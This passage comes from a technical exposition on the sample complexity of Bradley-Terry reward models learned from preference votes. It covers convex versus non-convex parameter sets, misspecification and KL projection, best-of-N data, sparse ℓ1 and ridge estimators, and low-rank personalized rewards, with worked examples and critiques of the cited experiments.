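The proof of the bound d/(γ²n) compared the loss at θ̂ with the loss at θ*, so it needs both to be in Θ. It also used a lower bound γ on the slope of the logistic function, and this step might seem to need convexity. Taylor's theorem evaluates the curvature at a point between the two,

θ_t = (1 − t)θ* + tθ̂

which can fall outside a non-convex Θ, while γ covers only the parameters in Θ.

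However, the curvature depends on θ_t only through its reward differences. On pair i, the difference is (1 − t)θ*·xᵢ + tθ̂·xᵢ, which lies between θ*·xᵢ and θ̂·xᵢ. If every parameter in Θ gives reward differences between −R and R, then so does θ_t. The logistic slope is smallest at the ends of that range, so it is at least γ = σ′(R). The rest of the proof concerns only the noise in the votes. The bound therefore holds for any such Θ that contains θ*, including a finite set.

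### The rate when the model is wrong

Now let pᵢ be the true probability that the first response wins comparison i, and suppose that no θ in Θ reproduces all these probabilities. This can happen because the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model with a θ* outside Θ, or because they do not follow the model at all. Poor features are a common cause, and a later section covers them. The estimate can then only approach θ°, the parameter in Θ that minimizes the expected log-loss L(θ), where L(θ) is ℓ(θ) with each vote replaced by its probability pᵢ. The *excess loss* of θ is L(θ) − L(θ°).

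Take any other θ in Θ. If Θ is convex, then θ° + t(θ − θ°) is in Θ for every t between 0 and 1. Its expected loss cannot be below L(θ°), so the derivative at t = 0 cannot be negative:

∇L(θ°)·(θ − θ°) ≥ 0

This is the *first-order condition*. Taylor's theorem, with the same curvature bound as before, gives

L(θ) − L(θ°) ≥ ∇L(θ°)·(θ − θ°) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ°‖²_Σ

The first term on the right is nonnegative, so dropping it leaves

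‖θ − θ°‖²_Σ ≤ (2/γ)(L(θ) − L(θ°))

So if the set is convex, any parameter whose expected loss is close to the minimum gives reward differences close to those of θ°.

In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove this inequality for any convex class of bounded reward functions, whether or not the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model. For squared loss, *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* gives a corresponding inequality without the factor 2/γ.

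In the sum-to-zero example from the first section, the best parameter the constraint allowed was about (0.69, −0.34, −0.34). If the observed vote shares are the true probabilities, the gradient at that point is about (−0.11, −0.11, −0.11). Raising all three weights together would lower the loss, but they would then no longer sum to zero. The gradient is perpendicular to every direction the constraint allows, so the first-order condition holds with equality.

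#### From distance to a fast rate

The noise in the votes has a simple effect on the log-loss. Let eᵢ = yᵢ − pᵢ be the noise in vote i, and let g = −(1/n) ∑ᵢ eᵢxᵢ as before. Then

ℓ(θ) = L(θ) + g·θ

so the noise only tilts the expected loss. Write D = θ̂ − θ°. Because θ̂ minimizes ℓ over the convex set Θ, moving from θ̂ towards θ° cannot lower ℓ, which means ∇ℓ(θ̂)·D ≤ 0. The first-order condition gives ∇L(θ°)·D ≥ 0. The curvature of L between the two points then gives

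γ‖D‖²_Σ ≤ (∇L(θ̂) − ∇L(θ°))·D ≤ −g·D

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and the earlier bound on the noise finish the proof:

E‖θ̂ − θ°‖²_Σ ≤ d/(4γ²n) and E[L(θ̂) − L(θ°)] ≤ d/(4γn)

Over a convex set, the estimate approaches the best parameter, θ°, at the d/n rate even when the model is wrong. If the model is correct, θ° is the true parameter θ*, and the bound is four times smaller than the one that holds for any Θ. For 2048 features, reward differences of at most 1 and a root mean square error of 0.5, it requires about 53,000 comparisons instead of 212,000. The factor of 4 arises because an estimate from a non-convex set can jump across a gap in Θ. Noise that reaches just past the middle of the gap moves the estimate all the way across, about twice as far as the noise reached.

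Without convexity, ∇L(θ°)·D can be negative, and the only inequality left is L(θ̂) − L(θ°) ≤ −g·D. Since D can change reward differences by up to 2R, this gives an expected excess loss of at most R√(d/n). With R = 1 and 2048 features, this bound falls to 0.01 at about 20 million comparisons, compared with about 260,000 for the convex bound.

The problem disappears if the gradient at θ° is zero, because the first-order condition then holds for any Θ. The gradient is zero whenever the model is correct, and also when the model is wrong but θ° would be the best choice without the constraint. Non-convexity can therefore slow the rate only when the constraint excludes a better parameter.

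An earlier theorem by Pukdee and colleagues, in the paper on connectivity, does not assume convexity and bounds the gradient term by its absolute value. This leaves a term of 4(ε/γ)² in the bound on the squared distance to the best reward function, where ε is the root mean square gap between the true win probabilities and those of the best function in the class. If ε is 5 percentage points and reward differences are at most 1, this term alone allows a root mean square error of 0.5, even with unlimited data. If the class is convex, the gradient term has a favourable sign, so the 4(ε/γ)² term disappears.

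### An example with two candidates

A problem with one feature shows that the slow rate is real. Let every feature difference be x = 1, so that θ is the log-odds that the first response wins, and let Θ = {−1, +1}. The expected losses of the two candidates differ by

L(−1) − L(+1) = 2p − 1

where p = σ(θ*) is the true win probability. The MLE picks +1 if the first response wins most of the votes and −1 if it loses most of them.

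Suppose θ* = 1/√n. The better candidate is +1, but its expected loss is lower by only about 1/(2√n). The share of wins has a mean about 1/(4√n) above 50% and a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n), so the vote picks the wrong candidate about 31% of the time. The expected excess loss is therefore about 0.31 × 1/(2√n) ≈ 0.15/√n.

If Θ is instead the whole interval from −1 to +1, it contains θ*. The estimate has a variance of about 4/n, and near a tie the excess loss is about an eighth of the squared error, so the excess loss averages about 1/(2n). Each column of the table shows the excess loss relative to the best parameter in that column's set.

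| Comparisons n | True parameter θ* | Expected excess loss, two points | Expected excess loss, interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0015 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.00015 | 0.0000005 |

The two-point set also has a worse benchmark, because for large n even its better point has an expected loss about 0.12 higher than that of θ*.

The two sets differ in the table because the noise in a comparison of two parameters' losses is proportional to the distance between them. In the interval, once there are enough data, the parameters that still compete with θ* are all close to it, so the noise in those comparisons shrinks too. The two points are always 2 apart, so the noise in comparing them does not shrink in this way. *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (2019) similarly explains that minimizing the training error in classification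 can be slow because several near-minimizers can lie far apart.

The first-order condition fails in this way here. At θ° = +1, with p close to 1/2, the gradient term for the move to −1 is about −0.46 and the curvature term is about +0.46. These nearly cancel, so the two points have almost the same expected loss even though they are far apart.

A better selection rule would not help. For large n, votes generated with θ* = 1/√n are hard to distinguish from votes generated with θ* = −1/√n, so any rule that must return −1 or +1 will be wrong at least about 31% of the time in one of the two cases.

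#### When the smaller set wins

Now suppose θ* = +1, so the true parameter is one of the two points. The first response wins 73% of the time. After 100 votes, the chance that it has won half or fewer is below 1 in 100,000, and the expected excess loss of the two-point estimate is below 0.000003. The expected excess loss of the interval estimate is about 0.0025, because that estimate falls below 1 about half the time. The two-point estimate's expected excess loss shrinks exponentially with n, while the interval estimate's shrinks only like 1/n.

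If the designer has good reason to believe that the true parameter lies in a small non-convex set, filling in the set's gaps to make it convex discards useful information.

The slow 1/√n rate also requires θ* to take the hardest value for each sample size n. For any fixed θ* other than 0, the majority vote eventually identifies the better point, and the error then falls exponentially. For example, at θ* = 0.1 the slow behaviour lasts for a few hundred comparisons. At θ* = 0, the two points are equally good, so there is no excess loss.

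The difference between the sets can also be small when there are few votes per weight. In the one-feature design with 2048 features, 16 votes per weight and true weights of 0.25, the expected excess loss is about 0.04 if the parameter set allows only −1 or +1 for each weight, and about 0.03 if it allows any value between −1 and +1. With 1,600 votes per weight and true weights of 0.025, the first loss is about twelve times the second.

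### Older results and remedies

The distinction between convex and non-convex sets is older than the work on reward models. According to *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015), Lee, Bartlett and Williamson showed in 1998 that a convex class allows a 1/n rate for squared loss even when the model is wrong, and Li obtained the corresponding result for log-loss in 1999. The article also cites Shahar Mendelson's 2008 result that if the class is not convex, picking the function with the lowest training loss cannot have a fast rate that holds uniformly over all data distributions.

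*On aggregation for heavy-tailed classes* (2015) describes the difference in terms of where the target lies. With squared loss, every target is well placed if the class is convex, but a non-convex class has some badly placed targets, for which no procedure that must return a member of the class achieves the fast rate. The two-point example has such a target near 0. For convex classes, *Learning without Concentration* (Mendelson, 2014) proves sharp bounds for squared loss without assuming that the functions or the targets are bounded.

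For log-loss, the answer depends on whether the Bradley-Terry model is described by its rewards or by its predicted probabilities. The set of rewards is convex because averaging linear rewards gives another linear reward, but the set of predicted probabilities is generally not convex, as the mixture predictor in the previous section showed. The proof above works with rewards, which introduces the factor 1/γ. *Localization, Convexity, and Star Aggregation* (2021) works with probabilities instead. Its *regularized star estimator* mixes the predictions of at most two models and attains a fast rate that depends only logarithmically on the radius B. Like the mixture predictor, it does not provide a single reward.

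Non-convex sets also arise when developers choose among finished models. Suppose a team has trained 20 reward models and keeps the one with the lowest log-loss on 1,000 held-out votes. The set of 20 candidates is finite, so it is not convex. *Optimal learning with Q-aggregation* (2013) stresses that this kind of selection depends critically on whether the set searched is convex, even when the loss is convex.

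*Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation* shows that the best possible rate for N candidates and n votes is (log N)/n for sufficiently curved losses, including the logistic loss, and √((log N)/n) for losses such as classification error. For 20 candidates and 1,000 votes, these rates are 0.003 and 0.055, up to constants. To reach the 0.003 rate, the team generally has to allow combinations of candidates.

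The learner could search over all weighted averages of the 20 models, which form a convex set. But that set has 19 free weights, and the data needed grows in proportion to the number of weights rather than its logarithm. Audibert's *star algorithm*, from 2008, searches a smaller set. It finds the model with the lowest loss, draws line segments from it to each of the others, and picks the best point on any segment. *Localization, Convexity, and Star Aggregation* shows that the star algorithm's error bound matches the one for the convex case for a range of curved losses.

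In the two-point example, the only segment is the whole interval from −1 to +1, so the star algorithm gives the interval estimate. For linear rewards in general, the algorithm returns a weighted average of two candidate parameter vectors, which defines a linear reward that can score responses. If each candidate has at most k nonzero weights, the average has at most 2k.

### What does a misspecified model converge to?

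With enough data, the estimate approaches θ°, but that definition does not say how θ° relates to people's actual preferences. Pukdee and colleagues answer this by splitting the expected log-loss. On a pair where the first response truly wins with probability p and the model predicts q, the expected loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p, q)

Here H(p) is the entropy of the vote, which does not depend on the model, and KL(p, q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted vote. The best parameter therefore minimizes the average divergence over the compared pairs, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it. So the fit converges to the *KL projection* of the true preferences, the closest Bradley-Terry model in the class. If the class contains the true preferences, the divergence is zero and the fit recovers them on every pair that annotators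 compare.

The weights can change the limit itself. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 75% of the time. No scores can reproduce this cycle. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the projection gives all three responses the same score. If they compare A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the projection ranks A first, C second and B last. It then predicts that A beats B about 60% of the time, and that A beats C and C beats B about 55% of the time each, although the true rate for both of the last two is 25%.

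Comparing some pairs more often changes how precisely the votes determine θ*, but it changes the parameter that the estimate approaches only if the model is wrong.

#### A test with cyclic preferences

Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection result in the same 16-item synthetic setting as their connectivity experiments. They started from votes that follow a known reward r* and added cycles. For three responses a, b and c, they raised the rates at which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and lowered the reverse rates to match. Each response gains as many wins as it loses, so the gradient of the expected loss at r* stays at zero and r* remains the projection. They trained networks on the votes with and without cycles, using five random seeds.

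| Comparisons | Reward error, Bradley-Terry votes | Reward error, cyclic votes | Probability error, Bradley-Terry votes | Probability error, cyclic votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 32,768 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The reward error is the root mean square distance to r*, and the probability error is the mean absolute error in the predicted win probabilities. The reward error fell about equally for both kinds of votes, as expected from the projection result. The probability error remained higher for cyclic votes because no set of scores can represent a cycle.

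The rate of improvement is less convincing. The number of comparisons grew by a factor of 1,024, so an error proportional to 1/√n would have shrunk by a factor of 32. For Bradley-Terry votes, the error shrank by a factor of 2.5 and barely changed over the last fourfold increase in data. Imperfect training of the networks may be the reason, but misspecification cannot be, because these votes fit the model exactly.

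The misspecification in the test is also mild. A class of neural networks is generally non-convex, but here the gradient at r* is zero, so non-convexity cannot cause the slow rate seen in the two-point example. A harder test would use a class that excludes r* and contains two distant functions that fit almost equally well.

#### When do votes follow the model?

Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition that makes the Bradley-Terry model exact. Suppose that, for each prompt, the data collector draws the chosen response from a distribution p₊ and the rejected response independently from another distribution p₋. For two responses a and b, the odds that a is the chosen one are

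p₊(a)p₋(b) / (p₊(b)p₋(a))

Taking the logarithm gives r(a) − r(b) with r = log(p₊/p₋), so the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model. The condition can fail when the two responses depend on each other, for example when someone writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

It also fails for a common way of building preference data, *best-of-N sampling*. A language model generates N responses to a prompt, a judge marks the best as chosen, and one of the others is picked at random as the rejected response. In their later paper, Pukdee and colleagues assume that a hidden reward determines the best response without error. The better response in a pair is then always chosen, so the true probabilities are 0 and 1, and no finite reward can reproduce them.

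The proof compares this procedure with a reference version in which the rejected response is a fresh draw from the language model. The reference version satisfies the independence condition, so the Bradley-Terry model is exact and its reward ranks responses in the same order as the hidden reward. The two data distributions differ by an amount proportional to 1/(N − 1), and so do the expected losses of any bounded reward function. The reward that minimizes expected loss on one distribution therefore nearly minimizes it on the other. Given this small excess loss, the lemma on convex classes bounds the mean squared gap between the two rewards' differences by c/(N − 1), where c depends on the bound on rewards. If the rejected response is the worst of the N instead of a random one, the gap shrinks exponentially in N.

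The proof uses convexity only in this last step, but the bound on rewards limits what the result implies about rankings. When there are many possible responses, the reference reward separates the best response from the median one by about (N − 1) log 2. This is 10.4 for N = 16, so a class that limits reward differences to 10 excludes the reference reward. For large N, the theorem therefore seems to concern the best reward within the bounded class, and the paper does not prove that this reward keeps the exact ranking. Raising the bound along with N would include the reference reward, but the constant c grows exponentially with the bound and would soon outweigh the factor 1/(N − 1).

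## Can structure in the parameters reduce the data needed?

The d/n rate applies when the true parameter could be almost any vector in a large ball. A designer who can rule out most of those vectors in advance may need far fewer comparisons. The simplest such assumption is *sparsity*, which means that only k of the d weights are nonzero. Yao and colleagues give the example of a smartphone buyer who cares about price, camera quality and interface but ignores most other attributes.

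### Finding k features among d

If the designer knew which k features mattered, dropping the rest would reduce the large-sample error from 4d/n to 4k/n. Otherwise, the designer must also identify them from the votes. Yao and colleagues show that the best possible squared semi-norm error is then proportional to k log(d/k)/n.

Their upper bound is for an estimator that picks the vector that best fits the votes among those with at most k nonzero weights. The estimate and the true parameter together use at most 2k features. The proof for the ordinary MLE applies with 2k in place of d when these features are fixed in advance. Here they depend on the votes, so the proof has to bound the noise for every set of features the estimator might pick. There are at most (ed/k)^k such sets, where e ≈ 2.72. For each set, the chance of large noise falls exponentially with the size of the noise, so covering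 all the sets adds only the logarithm of their number, which is at most k log(d/k) + k.

The lower bound uses the same argument as the one for general parameters, but with sparse candidates. One step in the argument can make these candidates non-sparse. If the features are uncorrelated, the candidates stay sparse, because each eigenvector of Σ can be chosen to lie along a single feature.

For d = 2048 and k = 92 (the value of k comes from an experiment described below), k log(d/k) is about 285. This suggests that about a seventh as many comparisons would be enough, but it leaves out the constants. With reward differences of at most 1, the theorem guarantees a root mean square error of 0.5 only after about 1.5 million comparisons, while the bound for the ordinary MLE gives the same guarantee after 212,000. The search is also impossible in practice, since there are more than 10¹⁶⁰ ways to choose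 92 features from 2048.

### The ℓ1 penalty

A practical alternative is to add β‖θ‖₁ to the log-loss, where ‖θ‖₁ = |θ₁| + … + |θ_d| is the *ℓ1 norm*. The designer doesn't need to know k, and standard methods can minimize the penalized loss because it is convex.

In the one-feature design with nearly equal rewards, the ℓ1 penalty moves every estimated weight towards zero by the same amount, and any weight smaller than that amount becomes zero. Without a penalty, estimating 2048 weights with a root mean square error of 0.25 takes about 131,000 comparisons. If only 92 of the weights are nonzero and the noise is roughly normal, the best ℓ1 penalty reduces this to about 25,000 in the worst case, about a fifth as many.

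Yao and colleagues prove two rates for this estimator. The *slow rate* follows from a bound on the noise in the gradient g. Each of the d entries of g averages n noise terms, so the largest entry in magnitude is of order √(log d/n). The noise term in the error bound, −g·Δ, is at most this magnitude times ‖Δ‖₁. A penalty β at least as large as this magnitude outweighs the noise term, which leaves a squared error of order ‖θ*‖₁ √(log d/n). If θ* is k-sparse and has length at most B, then ‖θ*‖₁ is at most B√k.

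The slow rate holds no matter how strongly the features are correlated, and even if no weight is exactly zero. Its drawback is that, because of the square root, halving the root mean square error takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of the usual 4.

The *fast rate* is k log d/n, up to constants. It is close to the optimum, although for k = 92 the theorem's k log 2d is about 765, compared with about 285 for the optimal rate. Yao and colleagues note that Bellec and colleagues (2018) found practical methods that attain the optimal rate.

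#### The restricted eigenvalue condition

The fast rate requires the compared pairs to reveal any error that the ℓ1 estimate is likely to make. When β is at least twice the largest noise entry, the error's total absolute weight on the irrelevant features is at most three times its total on the k relevant ones. The *restricted eigenvalue condition* requires ‖v‖²_Σ ≥ ½‖v‖² for every vector v that satisfies this bound. It can hold even with fewer comparisons than features, as long as the directions without data spread their weight over many features.

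Correlated features can easily violate this condition. Take two features whose differences have mean square 1 and correlation ρ, and let v be 1 on the first feature, −1 on the second and 0 elsewhere. Then ‖v‖²_Σ = 2 − 2ρ and ‖v‖² = 2, so the condition fails if even one such pair among 2048 features has ρ above 0.5. Such pairs seem likely, because a language model computes all its features from the same text and nothing in ordinary pretraining keeps them uncorrelated.

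The proof also uses a stronger condition, *incoherence*, to limit the scale of each feature. Incoherence requires every entry of Σ to be within 1/(32k) of the corresponding entry of the identity matrix, which for k = 92 means correlations of at most about 0.0003. In a sample of 3,200 comparisons, even independent features have correlations of about 0.018 by chance. Rescaling the features would limit their scale without incoherence, so the weaker condition is probably enough.

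Another problem is that the restricted eigenvalue condition makes the feature vectors long. Each feature difference must have a mean square of at least ½, so with 2048 features some difference vectors have length at least 32. Yao and colleagues treat the maximum length L as a fixed constant when they define γ. With B = 1 and L = 32, their γ would be around 10⁻¹⁴, which is too small for the guarantee to be useful.

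The fast rate doesn't depend on this argument. Plan and Vershynin (2012), in *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression*, cite a result by Negahban and colleagues for features with independent, light-tailed entries. Under that result, about (k log d)/δ observations are enough for a squared error of δ when θ* is sparse and has length at most 1.

### Experiments with sparse reward models

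Yao and colleagues first tested the ℓ1 penalty on synthetic data with d = 100. They picked k features at random, drew their weights from a normal distribution, and scaled θ* to length 1. The features were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the votes followed the Bradley-Terry model. Over 20 repetitions, the penalized estimate had a smaller semi-norm error than the MLE. Its advantage grew as θ* became sparser, and was largest with few comparisons. In a separate search over penalty weights β, the best value shrank roughly as 1/√n, as the theorems suggest. Independent features are the favourable case for the theory, so these results are only weak evidence about correlated ones.

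They then trained reward models on the 2048 frozen features of Llama-3.2-1B, with β = 0.5/√n, which they did not tune. They used two sets of human preferences, rm-static, which compares machine-written responses, and SHP, which compares responses written by people. They report that the penalty raised test accuracy by at least 3% and that the penalized model did better at every sample size. On rm-static, about 4.5% of the weights (about 92) were nonzero at 800 comparisons and 7.5% (about 154) at 3,200. The shares for SHP were 4.2% and 7.2%.

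The gains were smaller when Yao and colleagues trained the whole network and penalized only its last layer. They estimated a gain of 0.9% for both Pythia-70M and Llama-3.2-1B on rm-static by fitting a curve to accuracy as a function of β. The table gives their averages over three to five runs, with the best β for each model.

| Model | rm-static, no penalty | rm-static, ℓ1 | SHP, no penalty | SHP, ℓ1 |
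|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 67.3% |

These figures probably overstate the gain, because they compare a single baseline with whichever of 13 penalties had the highest test accuracy. Moving from the 1B to the 3B model raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.1 points, more than the penalty did for any of the models.

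The frozen-feature result is the closer test of the theory, but its baseline is hard to interpret. Both 800 and 3,200 comparisons amount to fewer than two per feature. At that ratio, an unpenalized MLE often doesn't exist, and the result depends on when training stops. For the experiments on real data, the appendix lists a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a batch size of 16 for this model and one pass through the data. If the frozen-feature runs used these settings, 800 comparisons gave only 50 small steps. A ridge penalty might have helped as much as the ℓ1 penalty, so a tuned ridge baseline would be more informative.

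### Is the true reward sparse?

The value k = 92 describes an estimate, and the ℓ1 penalty produces sparse estimates whether or not the true parameters are sparse. The value also depends on the cutoff below which a weight is treated as zero, since ordinary gradient training rarely makes a weight exactly zero.

The counts seen on rm-static are weak evidence about how many true weights are zero, because a reward with no zero weights can produce them. In a simple model, all 2048 true weights are nonzero, each estimated weight is the true weight plus normal noise, and the penalty removes estimates below a cutoff. When the data quadruple, the noise and the cutoff both halve. If, at 800 comparisons, the true weights vary about 0.31 times as much as the noise and the cutoff keeps 4.5% of the weights, then the halved cutoff keeps 7.5% at 3,200 comparisons.

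Even when the true weights are sparse, the estimate may not have the right number of nonzero weights either. In the one-feature design above, the best ℓ1 penalty sets about 85% of the irrelevant weights to zero but leaves about 290 of them nonzero, three times the number of relevant weights.

Sparsity also depends on the coordinates. Rotating the features and θ* together leaves every reward unchanged but generally makes a sparse θ* dense. The assumption that most features don't matter has a clear meaning for hand-picked attributes, but it is much harder to justify in advance for the coordinates of a hidden layer.

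Identifying the relevant features takes stronger conditions than predicting votes. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*, study rankings that depend on a score for each item and on k features, such as the conditions of a horse race. They prove that the data can identify the parameters only if the comparisons connect all the items and every set of 2k features is linearly independent after removing the part that item scores could explain. The condition involves 2k features because two weight vectors with k nonzero entries each can differ in 2k entries. To find exactly the right features, their ℓ1 estimator also needs limited correlation between relevant and irrelevant features, and relevant weights that are not too small.

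The twelve-vote example from the first section shows the effect of making this assumption when it is false. Without pair C, the data don't determine θ* along the direction (1, −1, 1). Any two of the three features are linearly independent on pairs A and B, so the data would determine θ* uniquely if it had only one nonzero weight. With unlimited votes on those pairs, the one-feature estimate is (0.5, 0, 0). It fits both pairs exactly but gives the first response in pair C a 62% chance of winning, when the true chance is 82%.

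### Small convex sets and Gaussian width

The proof of the slow rate needs only a limit on how far noise can pull the estimate within the parameter set. *Gaussian width* measures this for any set K:

w(K) = E max h·(u − v), over u and v in K

where h is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The width is how far K extends in a random direction, averaged over directions and scaled up by about √d.

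Plan and Vershynin treat w(K)² as an effective dimension. For the unit ball, it is about 4d, or 8,192 when d = 2048. For a finite set of N vectors of length at most 1, it is at most of order log N. For k-sparse vectors of length at most 1, it is of order k log(2d/k). With k = 92 and the same d, sparsity reduces w(K)² to about 2,100, roughly a quarter of its value for the unit ball.

Filling in a set to make it convex doesn't change its width, because a linear function over the filled-in set reaches its maximum at one of the original points. The set of k-sparse vectors is not convex, but the convex set of vectors with length at most 1 and ℓ1 norm at most √k is only slightly wider. This larger set also contains vectors with many small weights, so θ* doesn't need exact zeros. Similarly, the set of all weighted averages of the 20 reward models in the previous section is no wider than the set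 of 20 models.

Plan and Vershynin apply this to measurements that record a single bit, such as a vote. Let yᵢ be +1 or −1, let xᵢ have independent standard normal entries, and let θ* have length 1. Their estimator picks the vector in K that maximizes ∑ᵢ yᵢ xᵢ·θ. It works because the average of yᵢxᵢ is λθ* plus noise, where λ is the correlation between the votes and the true reward differences. The estimate scores at least as well as θ*, so

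λ(1 − θ*·θ̂) ≤ noise·(θ̂ − θ*)

The right-hand side is at most of order w(K)/√n, and ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² is at most 2(1 − θ*·θ̂). The squared error is therefore at most of order w(K)/(λ√n), so the number of comparisons needed grows with w(K)². For sparse vectors, w(K)² is of order k log(2d/k), slightly better than the k log²(d/k) that *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming* (Plan and Vershynin, 2011) obtained for noiseless signs.

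The method never uses the logistic function, so it works even if the designer has the wrong model of how rewards turn into votes. In exchange, it recovers only the direction of θ*, which is enough for ranking but leaves the scale of the rewards unknown. The error also shrinks at the slow rate. According to Plan and Vershynin, this rate is the best possible for approximately sparse vectors even with real-valued measurements, so recording a single bit is worse by only a constant factor.

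The saving depends heavily on the features. If they are normally distributed but correlated, the guarantee for sparse vectors requires more comparisons, by a factor equal to the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. A ratio of 100 would far outweigh a fourfold saving. Discrete features can make recovery impossible when votes are nearly noiseless. If every feature difference is +1 or −1, the parameters (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) always give the same response the higher reward, so distinguishing them requires noise in the votes.

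#### Short parameter vectors

For a ball of radius B, the expected squared error also has the earlier bound 2BL/(γ√n), which doesn't contain d. This bound is informative only if short parameter vectors can produce sizeable reward differences. Suppose BL = 1 and the feature differences vary equally in 2048 directions. The typical reward difference is then at most 1/√2048 ≈ 0.02, so predicting a tie for every pair gives a smaller error than the bound guarantees at any practical sample size. A short vector can produce larger differences if most of the variation in the features lies in a few directions.

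### A decaying spectrum and a ridge penalty

Let s₁, …, s_d be the eigenvalues of Σ, which measure how much the feature differences vary in each direction. A ridge penalty multiplies the estimate in direction j by about s_j/(s_j + λ), where λ is proportional to the strength of the penalty. It leaves well-explored directions almost unchanged and shrinks the others towards zero. The sum of these fractions is the *spectral effective dimension*:

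d_λ = ∑ⱼ s_j/(s_j + λ)

When rewards are nearly equal, noise contributes at most 4d_λ/n to the squared semi-norm error, instead of 4d/n. Shrinkage adds a bias of at most λB²/4. A larger λ lowers the noise bound but raises the bias bound.

The table shows how much the spectrum can matter. It extends the ridge calculation from the section on few comparisons per feature to unequal eigenvalues. There are 2048 features, the eigenvalues add up to 1, and the true reward differences have a standard deviation of 1. The true weights have the same typical size in every direction.

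| Eigenvalues of Σ | Effective dimension | Comparisons for a root mean square error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1,536 | 32,000 |
| Proportional to 1/j | 620 | 13,000 |
| Proportional to 1/j² | 5 | 100 |

The last row has so few comparisons because the first direction accounts for 61% of the variation in reward, and the first five for 89%. A fast-decaying spectrum doesn't guarantee this, since the reward could depend on a direction in which the features hardly vary. If it depended only on the thousandth direction, the penalty used for the last row would shrink that direction's weight almost to zero, and the model would do no better than predicting ties.

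This is a real possibility for language-model features, because a subtle factual error may change the features much less than a change of length or style does, yet matter more to annotators. Developers can check by comparing held-out log-loss across several penalties. If the best penalty is close to zero, the spectrum does little to reduce the data needed.

### Rewards that differ between users

So far we have assumed that every annotator has the same θ*. Separate parameters for each user would fit disagreements better, but would multiply the data needed by the number of users. A *low-rank* model needs less data because it assumes that users differ in only a few ways.

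In Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, the user has a known vector u of d_u attributes, such as age and education, and the reward is

r(u, s, a) = uᵀMφ(s, a)

where M is an unknown d_u × d matrix. Without further structure, M has d_u·d free entries. If its rank is q, it is the product of a d_u × q matrix and a q × d matrix, which together have (d_u + d)q entries. Lee, Sun and Liu fit the two factors to the votes by gradient descent, use them to project the problem into a smaller space, and choose a pessimistic policy there. Their bound on the policy's loss is of order √((d_u + d)q/n), compared with √(d_u·d/n) for the method of Zhu and colleagues.

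With 20 user attributes, 2048 features and rank 3, the number of parameters falls from 40,960 to 6,204. At 16 comparisons per parameter, the data needed fall from about 655,000 comparisons to 99,000. Personalization with low rank still needs about three times as much data as a single reward for everyone, which would need 33,000 comparisons.

Lee, Sun and Liu report that their low-rank method has smaller losses than greedy and pessimistic policies that don't use low-rank structure, both in simulations and on the PersonalLLM benchmark. The differing preferences in PersonalLLM come from reward models, not people. If its simulated users are mixtures of a few reward models, their preferences have low rank by construction, so the benchmark doesn't show that human disagreement has low rank.

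*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) uses a similar structure without user attributes. It adds a shared linear layer on top of frozen features and gives each group of users its own weights on that layer's outputs. With ten groups, 2,048 features and three shared outputs, it has 6,174 parameters, while ten separate models would have 20,480. Such models do not determine what a system serving everyone should maximize. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists average, subgroup, personalized and robust objectives as candidates.

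#### When does sharing help?

The users in the data must vary in the traits that will matter when the system is used. Lee, Sun and Liu describe a system that learns from college students' data but will serve preschool children. If the students' ages hardly vary, their votes contain little information about the effect of age, and predictions for children require extending a linear trend far beyond the data.

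In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) studies a model in which users share an unknown set of features and each user has separate weights on them. The central condition, diversity, is that users' weights span the directions in which errors in the shared features could change someone's best response. Kang proves that when diversity holds, a simple greedy learner has a bounded total loss, however long it runs. With data collected in advance, the number of comparisons needed for a loss of ε grows only like log(1/ε). If diversity fails, the total loss grows at least logarithmically with time for every learner in a broad class.

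These fast rates also require every user's best response to beat all others by a fixed margin. For a fixed, finite group of users, diversity in Kang's sense seems to follow from the paper's other assumptions. If two versions of the shared features differ only in directions that no user cares about, they give every user the same rewards and so the same best responses. Diversity probably matters more when the system must serve new users.

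Kang notes that some studies found personalized reward models better than a single shared model, while Rezk and colleagues (2025) found that models without personalization often did as well or better.

#### Rankings across tasks

Low rank can also link rankings of language models on different tasks. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) arranges the scores in a matrix with one row per task and one column per model. With m tasks and m models, estimating a matrix of fixed, low rank requires a number of comparisons roughly proportional to m, whereas ranking the models separately for each task requires about m². The method first fits the whole matrix with a penalty on the *nuclear norm*, the sum of its singular values, and then refines each row. The refinement is needed because a few scores can have large errors even when the average error is small, and an accurate ranking requires all the scores to be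 accurate. The reduction in data requires that the comparisons be spread across all the tasks and that every pattern in the scores be strong enough to detect.

The nuclear norm plays the same role for low-rank matrices as the ℓ1 norm does for sparse vectors. Plan and Vershynin use Gaussian width to show that about (n₁ + n₂)q noiseless one-bit measurements are enough for an n₁ × n₂ matrix of rank q. They offer this only as a benchmark, because it assumes each measurement weights all the matrix entries by independent normal random numbers. In Lee, Sun and Liu's model, a vote measures M only through one user's attributes and one feature difference, so how much it helps estimate M depends on how varied the users and responses are.

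### Low-rank models of cyclic preferences

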